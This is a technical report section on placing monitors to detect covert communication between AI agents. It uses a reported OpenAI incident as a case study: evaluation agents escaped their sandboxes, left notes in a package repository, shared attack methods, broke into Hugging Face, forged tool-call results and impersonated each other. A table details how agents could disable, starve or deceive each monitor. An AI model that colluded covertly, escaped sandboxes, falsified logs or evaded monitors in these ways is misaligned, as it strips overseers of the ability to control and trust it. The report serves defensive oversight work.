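The table below applies these limits to the three-host example. It assumes the agents encrypt their connections, each agent has its own network address, and Host 1 runs ordinary VMs on an ordinary virtual switch. The hypervisor column describes a monitor at that switch that doesn't read the VMs' memory. The monitor in Host 2's kernel hooks the encryption functions, as AgentSight does, and every harness logs its tool calls. "Metadata only" means addresses, times and sizes.

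| Path | Physical switch | Hypervisor | Host 2's kernel | Harness | File store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Nothing | Metadata only | Nothing | Content | Nothing |
| C to D | Nothing | Nothing | Content | Content | Nothing |
| A to C | Metadata only | Metadata only | Content | Content | Nothing |
| A to D, through a file | Metadata only | Metadata only | Content | Content | Content |

The exchange is harder to follow than it looks in the last row, because only the file store has a readable record of both A's write and D's read. The hypervisor handles only the write, and Host 2's kernel handles only the read. The harness cell combines two logs, one from each agent.

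Several cells depend on the assumptions. Without the hooks, the kernel monitor would get only metadata on the three paths it covers. The harness logs might not include a message that a script sent. The hypervisor's three "metadata only" cells could change to "content" if the monitor used introspection to find the text in memory, but this wouldn't work if A and B ran in confidential VMs.

If the operator gives A and B direct access to Host 1's network card through SR-IOV and changes nothing else, three table cells change, all in the hypervisor column.

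| Path | Hypervisor before | Hypervisor after | Points that still record the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Metadata only | Nothing | Harnesses |
| A to C | Metadata only | Nothing | Physical switch, Host 2's kernel, harnesses |
| A to D, through a file | Metadata only | Nothing | Physical switch, Host 2's kernel, harnesses, file store |

The change matters most for A and B. The card's own switch can pass their packets from one VM to the other. When it does, the only record is the logs inside the agents' own VMs, and the operator has nothing to check them against. If the card can send all its packets to the physical switch, and the operator turns on reflective relay there, the physical switch's cell for A to B changes from "nothing" to "metadata only".

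## What if agents communicate through a service they share?

When A saves a file to the store on Host 3 and D reads it later, the store handles both halves of the exchange, but as separate requests from two clients. An overseer can connect the requests only if the store's log contains the right details.

### Two ordinary requests

A monitor built for messages expects a sender, a recipient and some content passing between them. The store's log for one afternoon might contain these entries:

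| Time | Client | Request | Object | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | A | Write | `notes/parser.txt` | 900 bytes |
| 14:20:45 | B | Read | `data/tests.csv` | 48 kilobytes |
| 16:47:12 | D | List | `notes/` | 2 kilobytes |
| 16:47:13 | D | Read | `notes/parser.txt` | 900 bytes |

The first entry has no recipient and the last has no sender, so a monitor that counts who contacts whom would record only that each agent contacted the store.

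Both agents have permission to use the directory, so neither request breaks a rule. The requests are also two hours and 45 minutes apart, and a busy store could handle thousands of others in between. A monitor that looks for a response within a few minutes of each write would miss D's read.

### What the log has to contain

To find such exchanges, an operator can search the log for a write w and a read r that meet three conditions:

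agent(w) ≠ agent(r)

object(w) = object(r)

time(w) < time(r)

There must also be no other write to the same object between the two. If B replaces the file at 15:30, D reads B's text instead of A's. This is easy to check if the store numbers each version of an object and logs that number with every request.

| Field | What the overseer can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Whether A's file reached another agent or A read its own file |
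| The object and its version | Which write supplied the text that D read |
| The time | Whether D read the file before or after A changed it |
| The content | What A told D |

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI put many of their messages in directory names, so another agent could receive a message by listing a directory without opening any file. The log therefore has to cover list requests and the names they return.

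Many services log requests without the content because they already store it. This works until an agent overwrites or deletes it. Keeping old versions solves the problem but takes more storage.

Logging only the requests labelled as writes can also miss new objects, because a read request can create one. A package repository, for example, often works as a cache, fetching a package from outside when a client first asks for it and saving a copy for the next client. The log should therefore include every new object, whatever kind of request created it.

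The search will return many harmless pairs. If one agent publishes a package and 500 others download it, the log contains 500 pairs. How suspicious a pair is depends on the service. In a working directory, agents build on one another's files all day, so the operator has to read the content to find anything unusual. In a repository that agents only need for downloading outside software, one agent should almost never read an object that another wrote, so even a few pairs deserve attention.

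Information can also pass through an intermediary. If B reads A's file and writes a summary that D reads, the search finds a pair from A to B and another from B to D, but it doesn't show that anything from A reached D.

### Shared credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that gives a client access to a service. If A and D use the same credential, the log lists both under one name. A's write and D's read then look like one client saving a file and fetching it later, so the search for pairs of different agents returns nothing.

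When n agents share a credential, a write and a later read could belong to any of n(n - 1) combinations of sender and recipient, or to one agent reading its own file. That is 12 combinations for the four agents in the example and about 1.4 million for 1,200 agents.

OpenAI gave many of its research agents one shared credential for an internal package repository, which ran on JFrog Artifactory. According to OpenAI's incident report, the credential was meant for installing software. From May 2026, agents used it to leave notes for each other, without having to break in. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on July 5 and 6, but its report doesn't describe replacing it with individual credentials.

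Agents were soon exchanging messages in the repository again, and outside investigators had to identify the writers by other means. The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR (Wijk and Cotra) and Redwood Research (Greenblatt), worked from a copy of the messages and about 1,300 agent transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). To check that they had the right transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

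This shows that endpoint records can identify agents when the service's records don't, but the work was slow. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate those times. They also had to consider whether agents had altered some of their own records. The whole investigation took six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 in credits for the AI models that read the transcripts.

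The agents signed many messages with names they had chosen. A signature helps a reader follow the conversation, but it doesn't prove who wrote the message, because any agent can sign with any name.

It is better to issue a new credential to each agent instance when it starts, record which instance received it, and cancel it when the instance ends. If A misuses the store, the operator can also revoke A's credential and let B, C and D continue, whereas revoking a shared credential would stop all four.

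Even if each agent has its own credential, a request shows only which credential was used, not which agent used it. OpenAI's agents posted credentials they had found to their message board, where any other agent could pick them up. An operator can compare each credential with the network address it comes from, but containers behind address translation may share an address. It is safer to keep the credential out of the agent's endpoint and have a gateway add it to each request, as Tracekit Box's proxy does.

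### Gateways for tools and for agents

Two protocols cover much of what a gateway for agents would handle. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced and the Linux Foundation now hosts, lets agents find each other, negotiate and work together on long tasks.

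Suppose the operator puts an MCP gateway in front of the file store. A's write would then take this route:

1. A's model asks to save a file. A's harness sends the gateway the name of the tool, the name of the file and the text.
2. The gateway checks A's identity and logs the call.
3. The gateway applies its rules, for example on which directories A may change. It then refuses the call or passes it to the store.
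4. The store replies, and the gateway logs the reply before returning it to A's harness.

The encrypted connection from A ends at the gateway, so the gateway can log the request in readable form, with the tool and its arguments in separate fields. D's read passes through the same gateway, so both halves of the exchange are in one log, though the operator still has to join them. If the gateway uses a single credential of its own for the store, the store's log will list the gateway as the client for every request, and only the gateway's log will distinguish A from D.

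An A2A gateway has an easier task because each A2A message already has a sender and a recipient. Gosmar and Dahl note that A2A mainly serves pairs of agents, and that some patterns appear only across several agents. A gateway that handles every pair could look for those patterns, which separate monitors for each pair could not detect.

Both kinds of gateway miss requests that don't use MCP. When C ran its tests, the script fetched the parser from the store with an ordinary download program instead of an MCP call. The store could refuse every connection that doesn't come from the gateway. Such scripts would then have to go through the gateway or fail. If the store accepts direct connections, only its own log records both those and the requests that come through the gateway.

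OpenAI's experience suggests that this gap occurs in practice. The company trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It found that, in rare cases during training, agents learned to use improvised channels even when that tool was not enabled. A gateway on the official tool would not have recorded those messages.

### Checking before or after delivery

Gosmar and Dahl propose adding Sentinel Agents to a shared conversation. A Sentinel is a component that inspects messages on behalf of all the participants, and a separate Coordinator decides what to do about its alerts. It can, for example, quarantine an agent by dropping its messages. They compare three patterns:

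| Pattern | When the Sentinel checks a message | What it can prevent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before delivery | Before the message goes on | Can block the message itself | Every message waits |
| Passive copy | During or after delivery | Only later harm, once the Coordinator acts | Almost none |
| Hybrid | Before delivery for critical threats, afterwards for the rest | Can block the worst messages | Moderate |

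Inspection causes most of the delay, and the extra stop adds very little. Gosmar and Dahl cite measurements on a multi-agent system in which the protocol alone added about 7.2 milliseconds per handoff between agents. That was 0.11% of the total running time, which implies a total of about 6.5 seconds per handoff, nearly all of it spent running models.

They timed the inspection on a laptop. Fixed rules, which search for suspicious phrases, took well under a millisecond per message. A small language model, Qwen3 8B, took 5.6 seconds on average, and a larger one, Gemma 4 12B, took 9.5. They conclude that a local model of this kind can inspect copies of messages but is too slow to check interactive traffic before it is delivered.

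Blocking may be more practical for files in a shared store than for direct messages. Agent A saved its file almost three hours before D read it, so the store could have held the file for a ten-second check without delaying D. The checker would have to keep up, though, and one laptop running Gemma 4 would need almost eight days to check 70,000 messages, roughly the number that OpenAI's agents posted in five days in July.

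Accuracy is a bigger problem. Gosmar and Dahl tested a passive Sentinel on 1,000 synthetic messages. Half were attacks, such as attempts to override an agent's instructions or extract private data. Gemma 4 detected 419 of the 500 attacks and wrongly flagged 57 of the harmless messages. The fixed rules detected 130 attacks and wrongly flagged 50 harmless messages. At Gemma's rate, 10,000 harmless messages a day would produce about 1,140 false alarms.

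Letting either the rules or Gemma flag a message raised false alarms from 57 to 84 without detecting another attack. A cascade, in which two of the most precise rules could flag a message on their own and Gemma classified the rest, matched Gemma's accuracy and avoided 89 of the 1,000 model calls. This is a reasonable design for the hybrid pattern, although Gosmar and Dahl calculated the result from stored outputs and did not run a blocking Sentinel.

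Their tests also did not cover collusion, the problem that matters most for a shared store, and almost all of the 1,000 messages stood alone. The first note on OpenAI's message board was a request for a missing file, which contains no attack for a content filter to find. It was a warning sign only because agents on separate tasks should not have been asking each other for anything.

A second, smaller test used conversations of seven to 12 messages. One component looked for unusual behaviour, such as bursts of messages from one sender or repeated probing, without considering the content. It detected 40 of the 50 hostile conversations but also flagged half of the 50 harmless ones, each time because someone repeated a question for a legitimate reason. All ten hostile conversations it missed involved a change of sender. Behavioural monitoring therefore needs reliable identities as much as the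 search for writes and reads does, because agents that can change the name on their messages can get around a limit on messages per sender.

### Notes in a package repository

The OpenAI incident is the best-documented case of agents communicating through a shared service. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work separately, in isolated sandboxes without internet access. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and looked for other ways to pass. They got past their isolation by exploiting flaws in the package repository and other parts of the research environment. In July, some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

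OpenAI's report gives these dates for 2026:

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves the first note in the repository | No alert reported |
| May 26 | An internal team observes an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access | None described |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find running services | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
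| July 5 | Monitoring systems raise an alert after heavy use by agents makes the repository unavailable | Responders find unauthorised changes, take the repository offline and rebuild it with tighter restrictions |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume | – |
| July 8 | Agents start a new message board in the rebuilt repository | No alert reported |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | No alert reported |
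| July 19 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related calls by accounts associated with the repository | Responders begin stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

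All three alerts were for side effects of the agents' work. The port sweep was unusual network activity, the outage came from the volume of requests, and the July 19 alert concerned accounts and permissions. OpenAI's report mentions no monitor that checked what agents were writing to the repository.

Such a monitor would have had a lot of activity to detect. Wijk and colleagues report that within a few hours of the first message on the main July board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or roughly ten a minute. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

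A monitor might have detected a problem without understanding the messages, because a crude comparison with normal package downloads could have shown that something was wrong. The board occupied one area of the repository's cache, which contained about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it on July 20. About 1.2 million of these had the prefix that agents used to mark messages. From a first inspection of the others, Wijk and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use of the repository. They made this estimate afterwards, knowing what to look for, so we can't tell from it how soon a monitor could have detected the problem.

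Working out what the agents were doing would have been harder. Wijk and colleagues found that many messages were readable but difficult to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. The agents used abbreviations and invented terms, and discussed experiments described in earlier messages. An overseer reading the messages in the repository often needed the transcripts as well to understand them.

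A monitor in that one area would also have missed some communication, because agents had other boards in the same repository and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the area contained at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the repository during the period. Scans of the transcripts suggest that the other boards and outside services carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

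### Seen but not stopped

OpenAI failed to see the message board during two periods. The first lasted two weeks, from the first note on May 12 until the internal team saw the board on May 26. The second began on July 8, when agents started the new board, and lasted almost eleven days. A monitor at the repository could have shortened both periods.

Between these periods, OpenAI's staff knew about the board and did not stop it. On June 27, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, responders had identified the evaluation, the repository and its use as a message board. A monitor at the repository would have given them little new information. The responders lacked a rule for deciding when communication between supposedly separate agents should stop a run.

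The July 5 response involved both failures. Responders treated the outage as a security breach in the repository, fixed the weaknesses they had found and reported one to the software's developer. Evaluations resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance, although other staff had known about it for weeks. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

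Better placement might still have changed the June decision. By June 26, agents had begun using the board to share attack methods. OpenAI's report doesn't say how many of these messages the responders read the next day. An alert that quoted them would have been much harder to dismiss than a port sweep during a hacking test, where some scanning is normal.

This account of the alerts and responses comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's detection or response, and their transcripts begin on July 7.

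### OpenAI's changes since July

Early on July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The company then blocked the research agents' access to Artifactory and later removed the service from their environment. Cutting off access was the most direct remedy available because it stopped the agents from leaving messages there.

OpenAI's August report also says the company is setting up the same basic monitoring of identities, networks and management systems across all its research environments. It is adding sensors on hosts to detect unusual activity and attempts to gain privileges, as well as tripwires, decoys that no legitimate program should touch. Automated probes will test whether these controls work. OpenAI is also building a tool that can stop evaluations of a particular agent, workload or type of task.

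The other main change is at the endpoint. OpenAI has long monitored chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but mostly when staff used its models for coding. It has now extended this to training and evaluation of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check reasoning and tool calls for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

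The new rules for responders address the June failure more directly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A separate protocol will set out who has the authority to stop concerning behaviour and which behaviour requires escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

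OpenAI gave more detail on the monitoring system in October. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a first layer of activation probes, which look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should intervene. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that these agents analyse system records as well as transcripts, so they could catch activity that appears in only one of the two.

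OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it had already studied closely. The published result also covers only the escape, not the messages. OpenAI's earlier report appears to date the escape to July 9, a day after agents started the new board. It is unclear from the coverage whether the monitors would have flagged the first posts.

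An incident on September 20 was a better test because nobody had prepared for it. During training, a model found a way onto the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1. Detecting the incident and starting the review took minutes, while the July response had taken days, but this incident involved internet access by one model and not a conversation among many.

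The Tribune reports that the system now covers every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. It also covers all internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November 18, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, a Russian-language summary of OpenAI's announcement, mentions a three-week outside test by METR and Redwood Research that found weaknesses.

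OpenAI has also limited where its agents can communicate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train without live internet access and may communicate only with authorised agents. This makes monitoring simpler, since any exchange outside the approved channels is a violation regardless of its content. OpenAI has added checks for models that try to collaborate anyway. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's own test agents found that they could communicate through shared hardware. The checks matter because no service log would record that communication.

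Some shared services are hard to remove. After the July incident, OpenAI kept a few connections open for metrics, logging and authentication. Its test agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions. Agents can also exchange notes through a logging service that collects records from many agents' machines if they can both write to it and read from it, so those machines should be able to add records but not read them.

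## Which monitors can an agent disable or deceive?

An agent can defeat a monitor by switching it off, depriving it of data or giving it false data. Suppose A's harness logs every tool call. If A stops the logging program, the log ends. If A works through a script, as C did with its tests, the log continues but omits the connections the script makes. If A gains control of the software that reports results, the log may contain a result that no command produced.

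A log that stops is easier to notice than one with missing or false entries, provided someone checks that new entries are still arriving. A log with missing entries looks like the log of an agent that did little. False entries are worse than missing ones, because an overseer may rely on them to clear an agent of suspicion.

### The privilege each failure requires

The table lists what an agent would need to cause each failure in the three-host example. "Root" is the Linux administrator account, which can change almost anything on its machine, including the kernel. "Permission" means a right the operator may already have given the agent for its work.

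| Monitor | To switch it off | To deprive it of data | To give it false data | Other software the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Control of the harness's user account | Permission to run scripts | Control of the harness or of the software that runs its tool calls | The operating system and any program under the same account |
| Kernel monitor | Root on the machine | Root, or permission to use hardware that bypasses the kernel | Root on the machine | The rest of the kernel and the program that collects the records |
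| Hypervisor monitor | Control of the host | Root in the VM, or direct access to a network card | Root in the VM | The hypervisor and its management software |
| DPU monitor | Control of the DPU | Root on the host | Root on the host | The DPU's own operating system and management software |
| Physical switch monitor | Administrator access to the switch or the collector | Permission to contact an agent on the same host | Permission to send packets | The switch's software and the host records that match addresses to agents |
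| Service log | Administrator access to the service | Permission to use a different service | Another agent's credential | The service, its host and the system that issues credentials |

Because root inside a container is not root on the host, C may have full control of its container and still be unable to tamper with the monitor in Host 2's kernel, unless it escapes the container. Root in A's VM, however, includes control of the VM's kernel and any monitor there.

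Keeping data from a monitor generally takes less privilege than defeating it in other ways. An agent may be able to do this to the harness, switch and service log with only its normal permissions. Switching a monitor off is the hardest failure to cause, so an operator who protects only against that leaves the easier failures unaddressed.

An agent with an administrator's credentials doesn't need any of the privileges in the table. In July 2026, agents that gained control of a group of OpenAI's machines also obtained access tokens for the company's password storage and identity management systems. With the right token, an agent could turn off a monitor that it could not reach from its own VM. The operator should keep those tokens off every machine where agents run.

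### Why a lower position is usually safer

An agent has to cross at least one more boundary to reach a monitor that runs below its operating system. If A obtains root in its VM, it controls the harness log and any monitor in the VM's kernel, but it still needs a hypervisor flaw or a stolen credential to reach a monitor on the host. Cloud providers advertise this protection. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM, where code in the sandbox can't modify or disable it. That is true as long as the microVM's isolation holds.

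Isolation sometimes fails. According to OpenAI's incident report, on July 9 two agents separately gained root on the VM that contained their test sandbox. On July 19, agents escaped a container and gained root on the machine it ran on. The agents could then have reached any monitor that relied on those boundaries.

The July 9 break-in also shows the value of a control outside the machine. When one of the two agents tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, even though the agent had root on the VM. The agent later got out through the package repository, which had wider network access than the sandbox. Placing a monitor at a lower layer protects it from the software above, but doesn't stop an agent from getting out through a shared service.

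OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in VM-based sandboxes. It has put separate network controls on the sandbox and on the surrounding group of machines, and is adding safeguards to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. Its report advises other organisations to assume that models may attack the control environment.

A monitor in the hypervisor has to interpret memory and packets that agents wrote, so a bug in the monitor could let an agent attack it through that data. If the attack succeeds, the agent may gain control of every VM on the host instead of one. This is a good reason to keep the hypervisor monitor small and do the complicated analysis on a separate machine.

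### Monitoring from a separate card

A DPU sits in the host but has its own processor, memory and operating system. It can watch network traffic as the packets pass through the card, and some DPUs can also read the host's memory. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* documents a service of this kind for the company's BlueField cards:

1. The service identifies which version of the Linux kernel the host is running and loads a matching map of the kernel's memory.
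2. The card copies selected parts of the host's memory by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read memory without going through the host's processor.
3. Using the map, the service turns the raw bytes into a list of processes, open files and network connections.
4. A set of rules determines which of these to report as events and which as alerts. For example, clearing the history of a command shell raises an alert.

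The service runs on the DPU, so nobody has to install a collector on the host, and an agent with root on the host can't simply stop the service. A DPU would be especially useful on Host 2, where it would give the operator a monitoring point below the kernel without moving the containers into VMs.

Argus has the same semantic gap as introspection from a hypervisor and handles it in much the same way, by relying on the kernel's own data structures. An agent that controls the kernel may therefore be able to mislead it. Argus normally generates the memory map automatically, but if that fails, an administrator has to run a script on the monitored host and copy the result to the card. The administrator should do this before any agent starts work, because a compromised host could supply a false map.

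NVIDIA requires a setting at startup that affects how devices access the host's memory. Root on the host can change that setting, so the operator needs an alarm for when the DPU stops receiving usable data. Anyone who takes over the DPU may also be able to read the host's memory, including passwords.

Argus also scans at intervals, so it can miss short-lived processes. The operator can shorten the delay between scans. The operator sets maximum numbers of processes and open files, which should be well above what the host uses.

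Argus also needs a BlueField-3 card or later and a Linux system, and NVIDIA has tested it only with hypervisors based on KVM, which is built into Linux. It probably cannot read the encrypted memory of a confidential VM.

NVIDIA's promotional claims go further than this documentation supports. An older edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* promised a "ground-truth view" of running software and said that Argus doesn't access or expose user data. But Argus reads memory as the host's kernel has left it, so its view is only as reliable as the kernel. The current guide also lists shell commands and command-line arguments among the items Argus reports, and these can easily contain a message or a password.

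In *NVIDIA Brings Cybersecurity to Every AI Factory*, a blog post from the manufacturer, Ozery claims that Argus detects attacks up to 1,000 times faster than existing tools that need no software on the host. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks Argus misses. An independent test would have to measure missed detections, false alarms and the effect on the host's speed, and then repeat the measurements with an intruder in control of the host's kernel.

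### Accurate records of misleading content

Even a monitor that no agent can alter may mislead an overseer, because an accurate record of a message can contain false claims. If A tells C "All 48 tests passed" when 12 failed, an unencrypted copy from the switch will contain the false sentence exactly as A sent it. Likewise, if A saves a false report in the file store, the service log will contain the report exactly as A wrote it.

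An agent's proposal can mislead a reviewer even when nobody has altered the record of it, as a case from the attack on Hugging Face shows. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, and gave the change an innocuous description. Wijk and colleagues had a second AI model read the agent's transcript, but the model's summary did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

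A message's stated sender can be just as misleading. On July 13, one of the agents on OpenAI's message board said it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. Valid signatures showed that messages came from the same key holder, but no one had checked who that was. To tie a key to a particular agent, the operator would have to issue it, as with credentials.

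The best defence is to compare a claim with a record of the action it describes. If A reports that the tests passed, the overseer can look for the test process in the kernel's records and read the results file. In the OpenAI incident, comparing claims with the agents' reasoning was also useful. Wijk and colleagues found that agents planned in their reasoning how to make their actions look legitimate and showed little interest in disguising those plans. Later models may behave differently, so an operator shouldn't count on this.

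### Protecting the records

An agent that takes over a machine may try to change its existing records. The simplest protection is to copy each entry to another machine as soon as the monitor writes it. If Host 1 sends its log once a minute, an agent that gains root could change up to a minute of entries before they are sent. Sending each entry immediately shortens that to a fraction of a second. Entries written after the takeover remain suspect, but the earlier ones often matter most because they show how the agent gained control.

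This protection may require configuration. Argus, for example, writes its logs on the DPU and sends them to an outside collector only after the operator supplies an address. The sender should also number its entries and send a signal at regular intervals, even when it has nothing to report, so that the collector can distinguish a quiet host from one that has stopped reporting.

Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones, including deletion. The host's credential should only allow it to add entries. The storage administrator could probably lift the append-only restriction, so the administrator's account should have no connection to the systems that agents use.

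A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and in a chain each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint(i) = H(fingerprint(i - 1), entry(i))

A toy version of the chain can be calculated by hand. It starts from zero, and each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the number of bytes in the new entry, and dividing by 997. Suppose C's log has three entries, and someone later changes the recorded size of the upload from 450 bytes to 45.

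| Entry | Bytes | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. C downloads a file | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2. C uploads a file | 450, changed to 45 | 434 | 29 |
| 3. C downloads a list | 120 | 613 | 22 |

The second fingerprint is 434, the remainder of 31 × 900 + 450 = 28,350. Changing the upload from 450 bytes to 45 changes this fingerprint to 29. It also changes the third fingerprint, although nobody touched the third entry. An overseer who had stored the original third fingerprint, 613, elsewhere would know that the log had changed. With copies of all three fingerprints, the overseer could trace the change to the second entry.

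The copy stored elsewhere is essential because someone who controls the log can recalculate every fingerprint. The altered chain ending in 22 is consistent, and deleting the third entry also leaves a valid chain, ending in 434. The toy version has only 997 possible fingerprints, so it would be easy to find a different entry with the same fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cover the whole entry and make this practically impossible.

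With attestation, the monitor's hardware signs a statement of what software the monitor started with, and the collector accepts records only from a monitor that started with the approved version. This can prevent someone from replacing the monitor with a program that sends invented records. Attestation doesn't show that the monitor is still intact hours later, or that it received everything it should have.

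None of these protections can correct an entry that was false when the monitor wrote it, so if the monitor records a false test result, a hash chain will preserve it.

### Were the records in the OpenAI incident reliable?

OpenAI and the outside investigators describe the agents' tampering differently. OpenAI says the models sometimes tried to erase or falsify their outputs and logs to hide cheating from an automated grader, but that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its "graders or monitors ultimately see".

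Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false tool calls in at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the recorded result of a simple command was a test word that the command couldn't have produced. All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments. The true number is probably higher, because the AI model that searched the transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board.

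The investigators' report covers three kinds of record:

| Record | What Wijk and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Log files inside an agent's own container | Agents could edit or delete them, but recognised that these were not the authoritative record |
| Transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators | At least 96 contained false tool calls. No agent appeared to have changed earlier entries |
| The copy of the message board | Agents tried to edit or delete messages, without any apparent success |

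OpenAI's statement doesn't specify which logs its graders and monitors use. If the statement refers only to records the agents' software could not reach, it is compatible with the 96 altered transcripts. If it refers to the transcripts, the two accounts conflict, unless OpenAI means only that the tampering didn't change a grade or a monitor's decision.

I think the transcripts are the more likely meaning. The agents believed that a model would read their transcripts to check for cheating, but OpenAI ran no such check in this evaluation. Wijk and colleagues guess that, if it had, the model would have read transcripts like the ones they received. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and it was not their job to confirm it. OpenAI's statement also draws on a much wider review of training and evaluation runs, while the transcripts come from one week in July. The published evidence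 therefore doesn't establish that the two reports concern the same records. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the 96 transcripts with records made outside the agents' containers.

The false entries did not let agents receive results that were missing from the transcript, and the agents' preparations remained visible there. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They consider it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy of the board, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI made that copy on July 20, after agents had held administrator access to the machines running the repository.

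### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails open if the agent can continue when the control breaks down, and fails closed if the agent has to stop. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* documents both choices for a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses an agent can use. By default, the sandbox fails open, so the job runs without it if the sandbox program is missing or can't start. GitLab puts a warning in the job's log, but the agent can then reach any address that the machine running the job can reach.

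An administrator can make such jobs fail instead, and individual projects can't turn this requirement off. But GitLab warns that the requirement can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own container image or setup script, because the project then controls which program GitLab finds when it checks for the sandbox. For jobs that may run unprotected, GitLab recommends restricting outbound traffic where they run, for example with a firewall on the host. This is a sensible backup because it doesn't depend on the sandbox starting.

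GitLab fails open by default, meaning that a job still runs if its sandbox doesn't start, so accidental faults don't interrupt work. If the sandbox failed to start in 0.1% of 10,000 daily jobs, ten jobs a day would run unprotected. Failing closed would stop those jobs, which would be a nuisance, and letting them run may be harmless if the agents have no reason to misuse their freedom.

If an agent can make a control fail, it gains unsupervised access when the control fails open, but only stops its own work when the control fails closed. Controls on internet access and passwords should therefore fail closed, even if this causes some interruptions. The operator should also limit how much stops at once, because if C crashes the monitor in Host 2's kernel and everything on the host has to stop, D stops too.

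A recording monitor can't fail closed by itself, but the operator can set a gateway to refuse an agent's requests when the collector has received no signal from that agent's monitor for, for example, 30 seconds. This wouldn't help if the monitor were still sending its signal but its data were missing or false.

A monitoring system that relies on people also fails open if its alerts have no effect until somebody answers them. OpenAI is building a way to end an evaluation automatically if paged staff don't respond within a short time.

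## What does each placement cost?

The operator pays to collect, move, store and analyse data, and to have people review the alerts. A check that holds up messages also slows the agents, and reading content reduces privacy for anyone whose data the agents handle. The table gives a rough estimate of the largest expense or drawback at each monitoring point.

| Monitoring point | Largest cost | Main reason |
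|---|---|---|
| Physical or virtual switch | Transport and storage | A full copy includes every download and backup as well as the agents' messages |
| Hypervisor, with introspection | Collection | Engineers have to update the monitor when the kernel or harness changes |
| DPU | Collection | Every host needs a suitable card |
| Kernel | Analysis | One tool call can cause many events, and software has to link them to the agent's task |
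| Harness | Human review | Messages take little space, but somebody has to judge the alerts |
| Gateway that blocks | Added delay | Every call waits for a verdict |
| Shared service | Privacy | The text may come from many agents and several organisations |

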